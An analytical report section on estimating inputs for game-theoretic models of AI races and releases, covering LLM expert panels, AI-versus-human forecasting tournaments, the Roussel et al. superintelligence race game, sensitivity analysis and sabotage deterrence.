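One question in the ransomware study also shows how discussion can spread a mistake. The worksheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the average payment among victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The one Opus panellist who had read the question as the humans did then cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was unusually high. In the study of motor neurone disease, by contrast, a meeting helped an expert correct a misreading because the others had understood the question. With clearer wording, every simulated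 expert in the ransomware study started within 6% of $550,000. In the release game, the chance of completing one step of an attack in one round is at least as easy to misread, and there was no human panel to expose a misunderstanding.

Low cost is the main attraction of these panels. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11, so an analyst can afford to check whether the answers change with different language models or reworded questions. Landolt and colleagues used only one language model.

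### AI forecasters on questions that resolve

In a larger test, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses tournaments to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

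Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI models were probably level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. That objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

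GPT-5.1, the panellist in the release game, has a respectable forecasting record. With access to a news search, it ranked first among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran with a standard prompt in spring 2026. But it did not reach the overall top ten, whose combined forecasts did nearly as well as the professionals'.

This record is good evidence that language models can weigh information and state sensible probabilities. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the inputs to the release game. Typical tournament questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. These questions are precisely defined, forecasters can start from recent news and past figures, and the answer arrives within months. The release game needs inputs such as the weekly chance that an attacker with a particular AI will write an exploit,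 which nobody publishes.

Metaculus also used known answers to pick the best bots, choosing its team of ten by their scores on other questions. When Wilson instead pooled all 274 bots from the summer, the score fell from −0.26 to −12.08. An analyst whose questions never resolve cannot make that selection or tell whether a panel resembles the ten best bots or the other 264.

Some of the release game's inputs could become questions with checkable answers. A software company with early access to a new AI could record how many flaws it finds each week, how many patches it writes and how many of those pass their tests. Those records would replace the panel's estimates for the two most influential inputs and provide seed questions for a panel that still had to estimate the attacker's chances.

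## Whether states race to superintelligence: a game with estimates from the literature

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which two states, such as the United States and China, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. Because nobody can yet observe it, the paper takes its main risk estimate from published surveys.

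In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Critics reply that a state that stopped would hand victory to its rival. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, argue that pausing can serve a state's own interests if the state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough.

### Four possible worlds

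A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*. In a catastrophe, both get −*C*.

| Input | Meaning | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | The leader's advantage in computing power, research and so on | 0 (parity) upwards | Varied |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much worse a safe loss is than a safe win | 1 or 0.7 | Chosen |
| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Harm relative to the value of a safe win | 0 upwards | Varied |
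| Uncertainty, σ | How much luck affects who wins | 0.1 or 0.2 | Chosen |
| Safety level, *s* | Chance that the winner avoids catastrophe | 1 after pausing, 0.85 after racing | Surveys (for the 0.85) |

At parity, each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which raises its chance to 1/(1 + e⁻ᴮ). With σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the racing state's chance is 82%.

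With *W* = 1, mutual pausing is stable, meaning that neither state would gain by racing alone, if

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59.

Pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (eᴮ − 1) × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86.

If *C* is below 1.59, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If *C* is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between the two values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other (Trust).

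The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. With Δ = 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once *C* reaches 1.35, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

"Pausing" has an unusual meaning in this game, because a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The game has no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, although a moratorium would have that result while it lasted. To model a moratorium, an analyst would need to know how much each state values the present situation. If each state values it at 0.8 and a lone racer is sure to win, a moratorium is stable whenever *C* is at least 0.33, but at a value of 0.5, *C* has to be at least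 2.33.

### Where the 15% comes from

Only the 15% risk has an empirical source. Roussel and colleagues say in a footnote that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that 38% to 51.4% of the researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. They also cite a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes from an earlier survey. They call 15% an evidence-based estimate but show no calculation for it.

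None of these figures is the probability that the game takes as an input. The share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance would be the same if all of those researchers had answered 90%. An outcome can also be bad without being a catastrophe.

The large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked each participant one of three similar questions. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second added a limit of 100 years, and the third was about human inability to control advanced AI. Answers to the first had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A linear pool of the 1,321 answers would give this mean, so it is a better defence of 15% than the footnote.

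But the researchers estimated the overall risk from AI, whereas the game uses the risk if a state races and wins. An overall estimate also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence or the winner takes great care. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, an 80% chance that the winner will have raced if somebody does, and no risk otherwise. An overall risk of 5% then implies a risk of 12.5% from a racing winner, since 0.05/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.125. An overall risk of 16.2% implies about 40%. The true conversion could be quite different, because nobody asked the researchers for the two probabilities assumed here.

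The probability and the cost must also refer to the same event. Roussel and colleagues justify a probability above 5% by including disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control. If extinction has a 5% chance and a cost of 10, and lesser disasters have a 10% chance and a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.6. An analyst who multiplied the total risk of 15% by the cost of extinction would get 1.5.

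A sound elicitation would describe the event and ask experts how likely it is if a state that raced builds superintelligence first, and how likely it is if a state that paused builds it first. The game sets the second probability to zero. If it were 5%, and racing still gave an 82% chance of winning, the threshold for stable mutual pausing would rise from 1.59 to 2.69, because pausing would prevent less harm.

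### One number for both danger and speed

Using the survey median of 5% as the risk from racing moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. To see how much this matters, we assume *C* is lognormal with a median of 3 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 18. We invented these figures because none of the surveys included a question about *C*.

| | 15% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is at least | 1.59 | 2.93 |
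| Pausing is best even against a racing rival if *C* is at least | 8.86 | 5.16 |
| Probability of Preemption | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of Trust | 56% | 20% |
| Probability of Safe Harmony | 16% | 31% |

Mutual pausing is therefore stable with probability 0.72 if the risk is 15% and 0.51 if it is 5%. Yet the lower risk nearly doubles the chance that both states pause whatever the other does, because *s* also determines the boost from racing. Cutting the risk from 15% to 5% reduces a racer's chance of beating a pausing rival from 82% to 62%, which makes pausing alone less dangerous.

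At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer to a similar question was higher, at about 50%. With that risk, mutual pausing is stable even if *C* is zero, but a state facing a racing rival should pause only if *C* exceeds 73. It is odd that a greater risk from racing should make a state more reluctant to pause.

Skipping safety work may well make a state faster, but a survey about catastrophe does not measure how much faster. If racing gives an 82% chance of winning whatever the risk, then at a 5% risk the threshold for stable mutual pausing is 6.77, and *C* exceeds it with a probability of only 0.23. If racing gives a 60% chance of winning and the risk is 15%, the threshold is 0.11 and mutual pausing is almost certainly stable.

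The speed advantage should therefore have its own question. Experts could estimate the chance *p* that a racing state beats an equally capable rival that pauses. Then *B* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and they don't have to estimate σ, which has no obvious meaning outside the model.

### Parameters in other games

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain their adjustments to the survey more clearly. They study a treaty that countries would verify with tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. Cooperation is worth 1 and winning a race is worth *U*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If *d* is the risk of catastrophe in a race and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the treaty wins, the treaty is stable when

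*U* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie start from the survey's 5% median and argue that *d* should be at least 10%, because the survey answers allow for countries cooperating and probably leave out lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers. They also argue that states would consider a treaty only if they were already worried. This last reason is about what governments believe, so it supports a higher *d* in predictions of their behaviour but not in estimates of the actual danger.

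The value of *U* is based on argument alone. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, *U* would be between 2 and 10. If they cared little about gains beyond what they have, it would be close to 1. Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 as an upper limit. With *U* at 1.5 and a 10% risk, the treaty is stable if the first state to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning.

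Using the unadjusted figure of 5% changes that limit only to 70%, while raising *U* to 2 lowers it to 56%. *U* therefore affects the limit more, even though its value has weaker support. The paper also states that a treaty is stable for any *q* if the risk exceeds 1/*U*, but its inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. With *U* = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%.

RAND's game avoids the problem of finding numbers by using only symbols. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. A country that does not accelerate beats one that does with probability *x*. Each country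 accelerates whatever the other does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The parity example fits this formula. There *x* is 18% and the prize *A* − *B* is 1, so *c* has to exceed 0.32. A lone racer wins 82% of the time and then has a 15% chance of losing the prize and suffering *C*, so its expected loss is 0.123 × (1 + *C*). That exceeds 0.32 when *C* is above 1.59, the threshold in Roussel's game.

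The two games differ on whether pausing helps when the rival is already racing. In Roussel's, pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, because the pausing state may still win and would then be safe. In Abraham's, the countries incur *c* as soon as one of them accelerates, so the other gains nothing by holding back, however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in another game, where how bad a disaster would be has no effect on when a state deploys AGI. An analyst should therefore ask experts how much one state's restraint would lower the probability of a catastrophe before asking how bad it would be.

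Abraham and colleagues also consider a game of many rounds, in which each country chooses a strategy, keeps to it, and earns returns from lesser AI until AGI arrives. These returns make restraint easier to sustain if careful development earns more than acceleration, but acceleration could easily earn more. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.05 per round, *c* has to exceed 0.77 for mutual restraint to be stable, compared with 0.32 in the single-round game.

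The speed of safety research also affects whether developers race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Developing AI beyond what current safety research can handle creates a hazard, which is a risk of disaster per unit of time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If the firms respond only to the current state of the race, they cannot sustain restraint when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

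With α = 2 and β = 1, the values used in their illustrations, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1 if *g* is 0.5. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if *g* is 0.9, so firms can sustain restraint at a much lower hazard when safety research is fast. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems for longer. Experts or inspectors could estimate both how long firms can hide new systems and how fast safety research is.

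### Sobol indices

The parity example has two uncertain inputs, *C* and the risk from racing. Let the risk be 15% or 5% with equal probability, independently of *C*. Mutual pausing is then stable with an average probability of 0.61. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, show how much of the uncertainty comes from each input. If *Y* is the output and *X* an input, the first-order index is

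*S* = Var(E[*Y*|*X*]) / Var(*Y*).

This is the variance-based measure that Bosetti and colleagues used for energy costs. The total index is

*T* = 1 − Var(E[*Y*|all the other inputs]) / Var(*Y*),

which is the share of the variance that would remain on average if everything except *X* were known. The difference between *T* and *S* is the part that *X* contributes through interactions with other inputs.

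Here *Y* is 1 if mutual pausing is stable and 0 if not. The probability that it is stable is 0.61, so the variance of *Y* is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.24. Learning the risk would change that probability to 0.72 or 0.51. The variance of these two values is 0.011, so the risk's first-order index, its share of the variance of *Y*, is about 5%.

Learning *C* would settle whether mutual pausing is stable if *C* were below 1.59 or above 2.93. There is a 21% probability that *C* lies between those values, in which case mutual pausing would be stable only if the risk was 15%. The resulting variance is 0.184, so *C* has a first-order index of 78%. The remaining 18% comes from the interaction between *C* and the risk (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). The total indices are 95% for *C* and 22% for the risk.

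These figures, which seem to show that analysts should concentrate on *C*, depend on the link between danger and speed. If racing always gives an 82% chance of winning, the risk's first-order index rises from 5% to 24% and *C*'s falls from 78% to 51%. Neither Sobol indices nor the averages of absolute effects in Morris screening show the direction of an effect. For example, if *Y* is instead whether both states pause whatever the other does, the risk's index is 3%, which does not show that a higher risk makes pausing less likely in that case.

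An input held fixed has an index of zero, however doubtful its value. Both calculations kept *W* at 1, meaning a safe loss leaves a state with nothing. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. With a 15% risk, lowering *W* to 0.7 cuts the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81 and raises the probability that mutual pausing is stable from 0.72 to 0.88.

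### The value of better information

Analysts can spend years narrowing an estimate that would never change a decision. The expected value of perfect information is the most a decision maker should pay to learn the truth before choosing. It equals the expected payoff from choosing after learning the truth minus the expected payoff from the best choice available now.

For example, a government could prepare a treaty, which would lower its payoff by 1 but add 3 if mutual pausing is stable. If the probability of stability is 0.72, preparing the treaty has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.72 − 1 = 1.16. A government that knew whether pausing was stable would prepare the treaty only when it was, for an expected payoff of 0.72 × (3 − 1) = 1.44. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.44 − 1.16 = 0.28.

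Information is worth 0.49 at a probability of 0.51. The government should prepare the treaty in both cases, but at 0.51 it is more likely to waste its money. Information would be worth the most (0.67) at a probability of one third, where preparing the treaty and doing nothing have the same expected payoff.

If the government doesn't know which value of the risk is correct, learning both the risk and *C* is worth 0.39, and learning *C* alone is worth 0.28. Learning the risk alone is worth nothing, because the government would prepare the treaty at either value. Once it knows *C*, learning the risk is worth 0.11, because its best choice depends on the risk when *C* is between 1.59 and 2.93.

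The result changes if the government is considering inspections whose only purpose is to help states trust each other. These could yield a return in the Trust world, whose probability is 56% if the risk is 15% and 20% if the risk is 5%. With the same cost and return as before, the inspections are worthwhile only if the risk is 15%, and learning only the risk is worth 0.20. Sobol indices cannot show this difference because they leave out the policy and its cost.

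### Whose estimate of the cost

Whether states race depends on what their leaders believe *C* to be. If they think it is 1, both states race, even if every expert thinks it is 10. An analyst who used the experts' figure would predict that each state will pause regardless of what the other does. The experts' estimate is still the right one for judging whether a moratorium would be good for the world.

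Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs to future work. They nevertheless argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and a declaration by 28 countries at the first AI safety summit. This evidence shows concern but reveals little about *C*, which is measured relative to the value of winning. If leaders start to give both catastrophe and victory twice as much weight, *C* stays the same. Most of the polls cited are also American, although the game depends on Chinese leaders' views as well.

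Different inputs need different experts. AI safety researchers may be the best people to estimate the chance of losing control, and engineers the speed a state gains by cutting corners, but specialists on the two governments are better placed to estimate the leaders' *C*. General machine learning researchers aren't an obvious choice for any of these. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Good general forecasters might give better probabilities once specialists have worked out what to ask.

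Experts' estimates are also comparable only if the experts mean the same thing by "superintelligence" and "loss of control". Some experts reject these concepts and cannot give a useful probability, but leaving them out would bias the panel towards people who are already worried. An analyst can look for such problems with a pile sort, a method from anthropology in which participants group cards with key terms on them and explain their choices. If two experts have different theories of how control could fail, the analyst can run the game separately for each.

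The questions about leaders should cover both governments together, because mutual pausing is stable only if each state's own *C* is above the threshold. If the two values are independent, each with the distribution used above, the probability that mutual pausing is stable falls from 0.72 to 0.52 with a 15% risk, and from 0.51 to 0.26 with a 5% risk. If they always rise and fall together, the probability is unchanged.

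In the Trust world, each state's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is 15%, a state whose *C* is 3 should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. That threshold rises to 79% if its *C* is 2 and falls to 20% if its *C* is 5. A modeller who wants to know whether a moratorium will happen, not only whether it could last, also has to elicit these expectations.

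### Adding a threat of sabotage

A state could also deter a rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of games between the United States and China. In the one-round version, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

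Including the threat of sabotage requires several more parameters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence depends on clear red lines, monitoring, the ability and will to attack, and a large enough punishment. A simple way to include these in the parity example is to let *z* be the chance that a racing state loses everything to sabotage. At a 15% risk, a state that puts *C* at zero would gain nothing by racing against a pausing rival if *z* is at least 28%. A 70% chance that the rival detects the race, a 60% chance that it then attacks and a 70% chance that the attack works give a *z* of 29%, just above that threshold. If all three chances are 60%, *z* is 22%, which is too low.

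A weaker threat can still have an effect. With *z* at 15%, the value of *C* above which a state will not race against a pausing rival falls from 1.59 to 0.87. If *C* has the distribution used above, the probability that the state races falls from 28% to 13%, a deterrence effect of 15 percentage points. A secret ability to sabotage, like a hidden safeguard, has no deterrent effect.

False alarms make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent. If a pausing state also has a 10% chance of losing everything to mistaken sabotage, *z* has to reach 35% to deter a state that puts *C* at zero. Experts should therefore estimate both how often monitors would mistake permitted research for a race and how often they would miss a real race.

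A state's willingness to attack depends on how likely the conflict is to escalate. A pausing state with a *C* of 3 has an expected payoff of −0.19 if its rival races and it does nothing. If sabotage has a 70% chance of working and would let the state win safely, attacking raises its expected payoff by 0.83, before counting the risk of war. The state should then accept up to an 8% chance of a war that is ten times as bad as a safe win is good.

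*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country has the necessary means short of nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects become more secure, which would leave only missile strikes and make deterrence dangerously unstable.

The RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Leaders with those beliefs would put *W*, the winner's advantage, close to 1. A high *W* makes racing more tempting, but it also makes a rival's threat of sabotage more believable. An analyst who sampled *W* and the willingness to attack independently would miss this connection.
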